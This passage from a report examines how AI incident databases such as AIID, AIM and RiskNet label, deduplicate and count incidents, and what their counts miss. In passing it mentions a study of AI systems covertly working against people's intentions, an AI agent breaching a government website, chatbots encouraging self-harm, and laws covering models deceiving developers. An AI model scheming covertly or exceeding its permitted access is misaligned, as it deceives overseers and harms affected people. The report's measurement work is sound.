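*Unmitigated?* (2026) also found that, when judging whether a passage in a company document acknowledged an AI risk, a model generally agreed with individual people more than they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.64–0.88, compared with 0.43–0.72). This can happen if the model makes fewer random errors than people do. *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports a small early test on AIID incidents in which two experts scored labels without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. GPT-4's labels averaged 7.73 out of 10 and the human labels 7.17, partly because the human labels contained typing errors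 and wrong locations.

### When people see the model's answer first

Agreement can also be high because the model influenced the human labels. For RiskNet's reference set, a language model proposed labels before the experts reviewed them. The experts reached a kappa of 0.74 with each other, but some of that agreement may come from seeing the same suggestions. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers marked whether they agreed with a model's labels for the work tasks involved in 100 incidents. The kappa between the model and their consensus was 0.76, which may also be inflated because the researchers saw the model's labels before making their judgments.

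*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) reports a recall of 0.91–0.97 for labels on 474 passages about AI in companies' annual reports. One person labelled the passages, and the researchers then reviewed every label the model disagreed with. This process tends to raise the model's score, because it misses mistakes shared by the person and the model and can change a human label to match the model's. Lambros and Wilson partly avoided the problem by having their reviewer record a judgement before seeing the models' votes, although the reviewer could still change it later.

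Clearer definitions can improve human labels. Anandayuvaraj and Tewari's two analysts initially agreed on 49% of their multiple-choice labels for software failures. The team revised the definitions over six rounds, and the analysts then agreed on 81% of labels across 31 incidents. Agreement fell to 46% in the fifth round and then reached 90% in the sixth, though each of those rounds covered only three incidents.

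## Can software tell when two reports describe the same incident?

Even with perfect labels, a program can miscount incidents. Counting one incident as two (*splitting*) makes the total too high, and counting two as one (*merging*) makes it too low. These errors can cancel out. If a program splits ten incidents in two and merges twenty others in pairs, the total is right but the records of all thirty incidents are wrong.

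A careful reader would hesitate over whether some reports describe the same incident. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. Atherton lists the crashes as two incidents in AIID. He also lists AI-generated airport videos of Kosovo voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti separately from similar videos of voters opposing him. A program that compares wording would probably rate each pair as nearly identical. Yet AIID has a single incident for Waymo robotaxis that entered closed construction zones in both Arizona and California.

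### How RiskNet groups its reports

Comparing every possible pair of RiskNet's 264,776 event-level reports would take about 35 billion comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues narrow the search first.

1. For each report, the program runs two searches for similar ones. One compares embeddings of the full text. The other compares embeddings of the extracted fields, such as the actor, the AI system, the cause and the outcome. Each search returns the 150 closest reports. The full text keeps details that the fields lose, while the fields leave out background that could make an unrelated story look similar.
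2. A small neural network scores each candidate pair from 0 to 1. It uses seven category fields, such as the type of harm, which either agree or don't, and ten text fields, such as the main actor, which can be more or less close in meaning. The cut-off for a match is 0.20.
3. The program builds clusters, each of which becomes one incident. A report can join a cluster only if it matches every report already there.

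The researchers trained the network on reports that the editors of AIID and AIAAIC had already grouped by incident. For every pair of reports about the same incident, they added three pairs about different incidents that the searches had ranked as similar, so that the network would learn to tell similar incidents apart.

The 17 fields don't include the date or the place, even though a report needs at least one of them to qualify for matching. The text field describing what happened may mention them, but the network can't directly check whether two crashes took place on the same day. Two similar crashes a month apart, involving the same carmaker, could easily count as a match.

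### Why chains of matches fail

Suppose a program has three reports:

- Report A describes a robotaxi hitting a cyclist in Phoenix in March.
- Report B covers a regulator's investigation and describes both the Phoenix crash and another in Austin in May.
- Report C describes the Austin crash.

Suppose there are three crash reports, and A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. A program that groups reports through chains of matches would put all three in one cluster and count one crash instead of two. RiskNet's rule keeps A and C in separate clusters and puts B in one of them.

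In early experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that chaining produced a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports, nearly as many as the finished dataset contains. This is unsurprising, because in the published test the network wrongly matched about 3% of the candidate pairs that described different incidents. At that rate, a report with 300 candidates would have about nine false matches, and one is enough to join two clusters.

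The strict rule can wrongly split one incident into two. Suppose instead that A is the first news story about the Phoenix crash, B is a long feature about it, and C is a report on a court ruling a year later. A and C share few details, so they don't match. The pattern of matches is the same as before, so RiskNet again creates two incidents, even though there was only one crash.

This kind of splitting becomes more likely as coverage grows, because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of reports. The network recognised 82.2% of the pairs that belonged together. If its misses were independent, the chance of keeping an incident whole would fall quickly:

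| Reports about the incident | Pairs that must all match | Chance that they all do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 6 | 31% |
| 5 | 10 | 14% |

In practice, a few unusual reports probably cause many of the misses, so the program should handle larger incidents better than this. It is still more likely to count them twice than smaller ones.

### How well RiskNet's matching works

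Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 351 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, using the editors' groupings as the reference set. Their scores imply roughly these results for individual pairs:

| Network's answer | Same incident | Different incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 7,570 | 7,390 |
| No match | 1,640 | 227,890 |

Precision was 0.506, so about half the matches were wrong, and recall was 0.822. Accuracy was 96.3%, barely above the 96.2% that a program would score by always answering "no match".

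The clusters are better than the pairwise matches, because an unrelated report would have to match every member of a cluster to join it. For scoring, each true incident was paired with a different predicted cluster, chosen to maximize total overlap. The F1 scores of these pairs averaged 0.895.

That score is a poor guide to whether the count is right. Suppose an incident has five reports, and the program puts four in one cluster and leaves the fifth on its own. The larger cluster has an F1 of 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89, almost the same as RiskNet's average, although the program has counted one incident as two. The leftover cluster isn't matched to any incident, so it doesn't lower the score further. In the test, the program produced 476 clusters from the 351 incidents, or 1.36 per incident. If it also merged some incidents, it must have created more than 125 extra clusters by splitting others.

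The program grouped the full dataset into 54,386 clusters, averaging 4.87 reports each. The 29.8% of clusters with only one report may include many false entries, but some are probably genuine reports that the strict rule separated from larger incidents.

The largest cluster has 151 reports, one more than the 150 that each search returns. This may be a coincidence, or the search limit may be splitting up the most heavily covered stories. Zhang and colleagues chose 150 because incidents in AIID and AIAAIC rarely have more than 40–50 reports, but a major story in a much bigger news archive could have many more.

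Dividing 54,386 by 1.36 gives about 40,000 incidents, but this correction is unreliable because two thirds of RiskNet's event-level reports come from a commercial collection of Chinese news that was not part of the test. That collection may contain more copies of the same article, which are easy to match, or more reports that are too vague to match easily.

### Suggesting matches to an editor

The task is easier if the program only has to produce a shortlist. Russo and colleagues built a program that compares a new report with every incident in AIID and ranks the incidents by similarity. They used an October 2024 copy of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and set aside 475 reports for testing. The table shows how often the correct incident made the shortlist.

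| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding model, title and text | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Same model, title only | 77.2% | 80.8% | 85.5% |
| Word matching (BM25) | 58.4% | 62.3% | 66.6% |

Judging by the researchers' other ranking scores, the model ranked the correct incident first about 95% of the time when it used both the title and text. The model is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so an organisation like AIID could afford to use it.

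However, every report in the test belonged to an incident that was already in the database. In practice, AIID receives about four submissions per incident, so roughly one in four is the first about its incident. The program would produce a shortlist for these too, because it has no rule for rejecting every suggestion. An editor can easily reject them all, but a program working alone would need a similarity threshold below which it opens a new incident, and the test didn't measure how well any threshold would work.

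The test may also have been easier than real use. AIID's editors write an incident's description from its reports, so the program may sometimes have matched a report with a summary of itself. The researchers also seem to have divided the data by report instead of by incident, which would let the model train on other reports about the incidents in the test. Zhang and colleagues warn against dividing their own data this way.

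In another experiment, Russo and colleagues added training reports in date order. Top-three accuracy was 92.1% with 571 reports, fell to 88.3% partway through, and reached 95.3% with 2,855. They have not yet tested the program with editors at work.

### How later coverage becomes a new incident

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage usually enters as a new event. According to the OECD, AIM checks for duplicates by comparing each new event's summary with the ten most similar summaries in the database and using a language model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

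Many AI incidents stay in the news for much longer than four days. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive use of ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. The AI Incident Database's *Adam Raine* page lists one incident with nine reports. AIM has at least two entries about his death. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) covers the lawsuit in August, and the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) covers his mother's campaign for new legislation the following April.

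Two more entries appear to cover the same case, though neither names him. The OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) reports in November that OpenAI denied responsibility for a 16-year-old's death. The OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) combines two deaths in one entry, so it probably duplicates one incident and merges it with another.

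A longer window alone wouldn't fix this, because AIM's comparison of summaries can also fail. On 6 November 2025, AIM added the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025). Five days later, it added the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025). Both entries describe seven lawsuits in California and have very similar titles and summaries, but AIM still lists them separately.

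Late entries also put incidents in the wrong month. When Australia announced plans for an AI regulator in November 2026, AIM added an entry dated 10 November. According to the OECD's explanation, the entry was labelled an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website, but the breach happened in June.

Other projects use longer windows. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected social media posts about AI systems that appeared to work covertly against people's intentions. It merged similar clusters of posts about the same product and type of action if they fell within 60 days of each other. People also checked 14 viral incidents by hand. According to the paper, the method could still miss duplicates or merge separate incidents. A longer window catches more late coverage but gives the program more chances to wrongly merge similar events.

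### What counts as one incident?

Some disagreements about counts come from the choice of unit, so better matching wouldn't resolve them. For example, an automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake. AIID records this as one incident, which suits a count of system failures but not a count of people harmed.

The search for chatbot self-harm cases by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much this matters. They wanted to count harmful conversations, and searched AIID as well as AIM. The two databases gave these figures:

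| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Harms in those cases | 1 | 4 |
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harms in the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

Depending on the row, the number tripled, quadrupled, rose sixfold, rose almost tenfold or rose at least 5,000-fold.

The OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025) summarises many reports and lawsuits. The researchers removed this kind of entry, a composite narrative, from the AIM results along with duplicates. A program can't correctly match such an entry to a single incident. If it merges the entry with one of the cases, the others seem to disappear, and if it keeps the entry separate, it counts the same deaths again.

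AIID's 12 entries for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three composites. Two of the composites account for nearly all the estimated harms. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a count of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm or other harms. Neither figure counts conversations in which a chatbot responded badly. For example, a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts may get an appropriate answer.

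Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining exactly what to count before searching. A database could also give composites their own type of record, with links to any individual incidents they mention, so that users can find the composites without adding them to the total. Even with an accurate count of cases, calculating a rate would require an estimate of how many people had such conversations.

### Why the databases' totals differ

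RiskNet's total is 37 times AIID's and almost six times the number of incidents in AIM, but the three projects don't count the same things.

| Database | Total | Main source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 (mid-2026) | Texts that contributors submit | Alleged harms and near harms |
| AIM | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (mid-2026) | News that Event Registry tags as AI-related | Harms, with plausible future harms as hazards |
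| RiskNet | 54,386 (sources up to 2025) | Large news archives, mostly Chinese by number of event-level reports | Realised and potential harms |

RiskNet includes potential harms, so it is fairer to compare it with AIM's combined total of 14,530 incidents and hazards. RiskNet is 3.7 times as large as that total. If it splits incidents as often as it did in the test, correcting for that would reduce the ratio to about 2.8. Removing AIM's own duplicates would raise the ratio.

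Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the sources, since the commercial Chinese collection supplied about 29 times as many of RiskNet's event-level reports as AIID and AIAAIC combined. Some of the extra clusters will be incidents that the other databases missed, and others will be made up of articles that RiskNet's language model wrongly accepted. Nobody has published a check of how many clusters are of each kind.

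Allmendinger and colleagues got a different total by combining AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They used a language model to remove AIM entries that reported no actual harm or in which AI played no part, then merged duplicates across the databases. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in AIM.

To find duplicates, they first joined records that shared an article or an AIID number. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and used a language model to decide which ones described the same incident. For incidents with both a database date and a known start of harm, the database date was a median of 117 days later. A 45-day window could therefore separate a record dated by the harm from one dated by a later lawsuit, unless the two shared an article.

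The instructions also told the model to keep records separate in uncertain cases, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge makes an incident disappear into another record. This is sensible for finding cases, since readers can ignore duplicates, but it tends to make the total count too high.

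## Which AI incidents never reach the database?

The accuracy tests described so far start from texts that somebody has written and a program has received. Many AI incidents never produce such a text. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database:

1. Detection: someone notices the harm.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
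3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

A fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates is likely to pass all six. At the other extreme, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem.

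Mengesha and colleagues don't give rates for the filters, so the rates below are invented to show how the losses add up, starting from 1,000 cases of each kind.

| Filter | Crashes that pass | Crashes left | Credit models that pass | Credit models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 99% | 990 | 30% | 300 |
| Attribution | 98% | 970 | 40% | 120 |
| Recording | 99% | 960 | 60% | 72 |
| Disclosure | 98% | 941 | 30% | 22 |
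| Capture | 95% | 894 | 50% | 11 |
| Scope | 99% | 885 | 90% | 10 |

Only 1% of the biased credit models reach the database, compared with 89% of the fatal crashes, even though no single filter stops more than 70% of the credit models. If the database listed equal numbers of each, there would be about 90 biased credit models in the world for every fatal crash.

Automated extraction mainly improves capture. If a program found every published report about the credit models, the number in the database would rise from 10 to 19. The other 981 would still be missing, nearly all because nobody had reported them. Extraction errors, such as RiskNet's failure to identify some event-level reports, add to these losses.

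There is some evidence about how incidents are noticed and disclosed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A slight bias against some applicants is probably harder to notice than a faulty cloud service. Individuals as well as companies can also have reasons not to disclose incidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on aviation records, cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers discourages incident reporting.

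An incident can take years to enter a database, even when someone died. The AI Incident Database's *Automated driving systems* page lists an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla reportedly running on Autopilot killed one person and seriously injured another. The crash is record number 1686, while a case from the 2025 school year is number 1300, so editors seem to have added the crash more than six years after it happened.

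### Which incidents get into the news?

Journalists in different countries emphasise different risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, they identified 12,385 articles that mentioned negative effects of AI and sorted those effects into seven categories. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of three categories; one article could mention several.

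| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Some of these differences may reflect real differences in harm. The articles also include general discussion, so the shares don't measure how many incidents each country's press reports. The sample is entirely in English, so it excludes coverage in Hindi and Hebrew newspapers.

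RiskNet includes news in English and Chinese but in few other languages. Apart from a commercial Chinese collection, most of its event-level reports come from an English-language archive. An incident in Brazil or Senegal is therefore unlikely to appear unless an English- or Chinese-language outlet covers it.

RiskNet's two main sources can't be compared directly either. The Chinese one contains negative AI news selected by a vendor, from October 2023 onwards, while the English one is a general archive that starts in 2022. If RiskNet shows more incidents in China than in the US, the reason could be that its developers bought a Chinese collection already filtered for negative AI news. Zhang and colleagues advise anyone comparing countries to publish the mix of sources alongside the counts.

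Within one country, coverage varies with an outlet's politics. Allaham and colleagues grouped 69 US news sites by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing sites and 36.2% of those from left-wing sites. For discrimination and toxic content, the figures were 36.1% and 24.9%. Right-wing sites covered social, economic and environmental harm less often, in 25.7% of articles compared with 36.7% for left-wing sites.

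Left-wing and right-wing sites covered different events even within the same category. On discrimination, right-wing sites covered Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing sites covered mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour and a false face-recognition match that led to the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant. A database that left out either group of sites could miss some of these cases. About two thirds of the sample's US articles came from left-wing or centre-left sites and 28% from right-wing or centre-right ones, though the researchers could use only free-to-read articles.

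Novelty also affects coverage. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student paper, grouped AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent in 2015–2018, then coverage of robots declined and stories about social harms grew. Generative AI dominated in 2023. The analysis can't show whether coverage of robots declined because interest faded or because there were fewer robot accidents.

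*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on how often AI failures are reported. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, but each failure becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect, but doesn't measure either.

Aviation suggests that news coverage of accidents depends more on how rare they are than on how old the technology is. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent. If AI follows the same pattern, news databases will miss a larger share of the harms that become common.

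Famous companies appear most often in the records, though their share is smaller than some figures suggest. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings. But the matching excluded incidents that didn't involve a company that files with the US securities regulator, and the five companies' matched incidents make up only about 16% of the full 9,001. Large companies also have more users, so they would probably lead the list even if journalists treated every company alike. Lesser-known developers may be missing even from incidents that do reach a database. The records list no developer or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use.

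Slow harms seem to drop out at a later stage, after journalists have reported them. Job losses, inequality and environmental damage together formed the most common category in the sample that Allaham and colleagues collected. But such stories often describe a trend with no specific date, place or victim, and RiskNet would classify many of them as discussion rather than incidents. None of RiskNet's six most common risk types belongs to this category. The comparison is rough, because the two projects used different news sources, RiskNet's labels are unreliable, and its taxonomy splits the category into several smaller types.

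A diffuse harm is more likely to be recorded if its victims can publicise it. One incident in the combined databases concerns changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60–80%. The outlets could report the harm themselves.

### Finding an article without being able to read it

Political scientists faced many of these problems before AI researchers did. GDELT, short for Global Data on Events, Location and Tone, extracts political events from news around the world and offers a searchable index of articles. Allaham and colleagues used it to build their sample, and their losses show how far apart an index and a usable collection can be:

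| Stage | Articles |
|---|---|
| Links that matched AI keywords | 921,057 |
| Left after restricting the list to recognised news sites | 178,172 |
| Successfully downloaded | 31,252 |

The first cut deliberately removed press releases and sites that republish other outlets' stories. More than four in five of the remaining articles were then lost unintentionally, because they had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. Takko and colleagues lost articles on cyberattacks in the same way and filled the gaps from Passeri's hand-made records, a backup that a fully automatic AI incident database would not have.

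Paywalls bias the sample towards free news. Dead links could also bias it towards recent news, because older articles have had more time to disappear. A program that searched today for incidents from 2018 might find fewer than one that had saved the articles at the time.

### How much do the databases miss?

Measuring coverage requires an independent list of incidents, and one of the few that exist covers self-driving cars. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. The crash must also meet a condition such as a death, a hospital visit, an airbag going off, a tow or a specified level of property damage. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 qualifying reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage.

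AIID has far fewer incidents than NHTSA. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in AIID between July 2014 and February 2025. From 2019 onwards there were never more than four a month, so AIID had at most 48 for 2024, or 9% of NHTSA's 537. The true share is probably much lower. AIID averaged about seven a year over the whole period, which is 1.3% of 537, although robotaxis were scarce in the early years. The 75 also include Teslas with a supervising driver, which NHTSA counts separately. If AIID still had no more than four a month in 2025, its share that year would be at most 5%.

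These percentages are approximate, partly because NHTSA counts reports rather than crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that several reports can describe one crash. If a fifth of the 2024 reports were duplicates, there would be about 430 crashes, and the upper limit would rise from 9% to 11%.

The rules also changed between the two years. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to log minor incidents such as scraping a car's underside when entering a parking lot, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The 2024 list may therefore include scrapes that the 2025 list leaves out.

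The news databases also contain events that a list of crashes would leave out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1300* covers at least 19 occasions on which Waymo cars reportedly passed stopped school buses. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) includes a robotaxi that drove its passenger into a police standoff with armed suspects. Measuring AIM's coverage would therefore require matching its Waymo entries to NHTSA's records one by one, rather than dividing one total by the other.

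Low coverage of minor crashes matters little to most users. It would be far more worrying if AIID missed one death in ten, but the totals don't separate crashes by severity, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

Users also cannot simply scale up AIID's numbers. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the collision reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. There were up to 22 of these reports a month, while AIID's monthly counts ranged from zero to four. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. This is partly due to chance, since counts as small as AIID's would fluctuate even if coverage were steady. But a user who multiplied each month's AIID figure by a fixed number would still get a poor estimate of that month's collisions, and the estimate would be zero in more than half of the months.

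Coverage of harmful chatbot conversations appears to be far lower. Mengesha and colleagues found six individual self-harm cases in AIID for 2025, while they estimate that about 4 million harmful conversations took place in the US that year, up from 2.4 million in 2024. This amounts to between one and two recorded cases per million harmful conversations.

The estimate of 4 million is probably too high. It relies on OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave undesirable answers in "challenging" conversations, where the answers are likely to be worse than average. It also implies about 243 million weekly US users by December 2025, and seems to count people more than once if they use several chatbots. Even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, AIID would have recorded fewer than two in every 10,000 cases. The cases it did record involved suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts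 that came to public attention, so they are weak evidence about typical conversations.

For some harms, an independent list exists but leaves out the role of AI. Mengesha and colleagues looked for AI-assisted cyberattacks that led to data breaches at large financial companies. For the year to October 2025, they found two matching entries in AIID and four in AIM. Verizon's annual survey of breaches recorded 50 at large financial companies over the same period, but did not record which of them involved AI. The databases could therefore cover anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all of the AI-assisted breaches.

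### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Where no official list exists, researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete ones to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease went unrecorded.

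Suppose database A has 200 incidents, database B has 300, and 60 are in both. A contains 60 of B's 300 incidents, or 20%. If B's incidents are typical of all incidents, A also contains about 20% of the total, which must then be 200 / 0.20 = 1,000. The general formula is:

total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

Together the databases contain 440 different incidents (200 + 300 − 60), so about 560 are missing from both.

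The formula assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Databases built from the same news break this assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, but journalists cover only 400 of them. A includes half of the 400 and B includes three quarters, so they still have 200 and 300 incidents, but they now share 150 (half of three quarters of 400). The formula gives 200 × 300 / 150 = 400, which is the number of incidents in the news. The estimate leaves out the other 600 because they can't appear in either database and so don't affect the overlap.

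Other errors push the estimate up. If a program recognises only 100 of the 150 shared incidents, the formula gives 600. Two databases that rely on news from different countries will also share few incidents, even if each covers its own region well. Both databases must also use the same definition of an incident, since a hazard that only one of them includes can never appear in both.

The published figures for AI incidents don't allow a real estimate. Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC combined and another 6,129 only in AIM, but don't report how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM. The answer depends heavily on that number:

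| Share of the 2,872 also in AIM | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Half | About 15,000 |
| A quarter | About 27,000 |
| A tenth | About 64,000 |

The matching program also kept records separate when in doubt, which would make the overlap look smaller and the total look larger. The lists' shared dependence on news would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is bigger. It would be better to compare lists drawn from different sources, such as news stories and complaints to a regulator.

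### What will new reporting laws add?

Mandatory reporting works on the disclosure filter, and Mengesha and colleagues identify three laws that require it for AI specifically. Sidhu and colleagues set out what each one covers:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
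| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same events as in California |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

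The reporting deadlines are short. Article 73 allows two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. By comparison, Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents.

But none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. Unless the authorities publish them, a program that reads public documents will find only what companies or journalists reveal separately.

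The biased credit model shows how much publication matters. The AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so a European version of the case could fall under Article 73 if the model broke laws against discrimination. The two state laws wouldn't apply. In the earlier example, people detected, attributed and recorded 72 of the 1,000 cases. If the law made companies report all 72 and the authorities published them, about 65 would enter the database instead of 10. If the reports stayed confidential, only 10 would enter. In either case, more than 900 would be missing because people didn't notice the harm, didn't connect it to AI or didn't record it.

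Voluntary reporting schemes can't supply the missing incident counts. NASA runs a long-standing scheme for aviation and, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen or to establish a stable trend.

Even a duty to investigate doesn't guarantee a public record. International rules govern how countries investigate aircraft accidents, but *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. The reasons included investigators' lack of capacity and uneven compliance with the rules.

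## What does a rising or falling count show?

Even if a program read every report correctly, the number of incidents it recorded would depend on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

*Exposure* is the amount of use that gives harm an opportunity to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, 20 in every million cause harm, and one harm in ten reaches the database. The database records 10 × 20 × 0.1 = 20 incidents. The next year's count could double in several ways:

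| What changed | Conversations | Harms per million | Chance of being recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| More use | 20 million | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| More harm per use | 10 million | 40 | 10% | 40 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| Much more use of a safer system | 40 million | 10 | 10% | 40 |

In the last row, the count doubles even though each conversation is half as risky. To tell these explanations apart, Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and check which grew faster.

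### Choosing what to count

The analyst first writes a question in a format called SORT, which stands for Subject (who or what is at risk), Opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), Risk event (the harm to count) and Timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" SORT is based on PICO, a format doctors use for clinical questions. The subject and opportunity define the exposure, so the analyst has to choose a denominator before searching for incidents.

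A narrow question can leave too few cases to compare. If the program that searches the incident databases finds fewer than three full matches in either period, it is not supposed to report a trend. By that rule, AIID's entries on chatbots and self-harm can't show a trend, because there were only two in 2024.

### Self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues ask how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads each year. NHTSA supplies the crash reports but doesn't collect mileage, so they had to estimate the mileage.

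An industry association published running totals of 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Drawing straight lines between these points gives about 57 million miles for 2024. For 2025, the researchers took Waymo's announcements that it had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, and scaled these up using Waymo's estimated share of the industry.

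| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

Waymo accounted for 49% of the industry's miles but 68% of its crash reports, and the researchers averaged the two to estimate its share of miles. This is a weak point, because using the share of crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors do. But the conclusion holds with either figure. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles using 49% alone and about 7.5 using 68% alone, both below 9.4.

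The 2025 change in NHTSA's reporting rules is harder to dismiss, because the same crashes would produce fewer reports in late 2025 than in 2024. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, the change took effect on 16 June, and usually only one company now has to report each crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that companies can also leave out minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was probably no more than $1,000.

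The new rules seem unlikely to explain the whole fall. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports, so the rules would have had to remove about 740. If 60% of the year's crashes happened after the change, that would be about 70% of the reports expected from that period. Still, the true fall in the crash rate was probably smaller than 42%.

### Chatbots and self-harm

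The second question concerns conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many does the chatbot encourage these, or fail to discourage them? Nobody publishes such a count, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of people in the US who use chatbots each week. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US. The researchers scaled this up to cover other chatbots.
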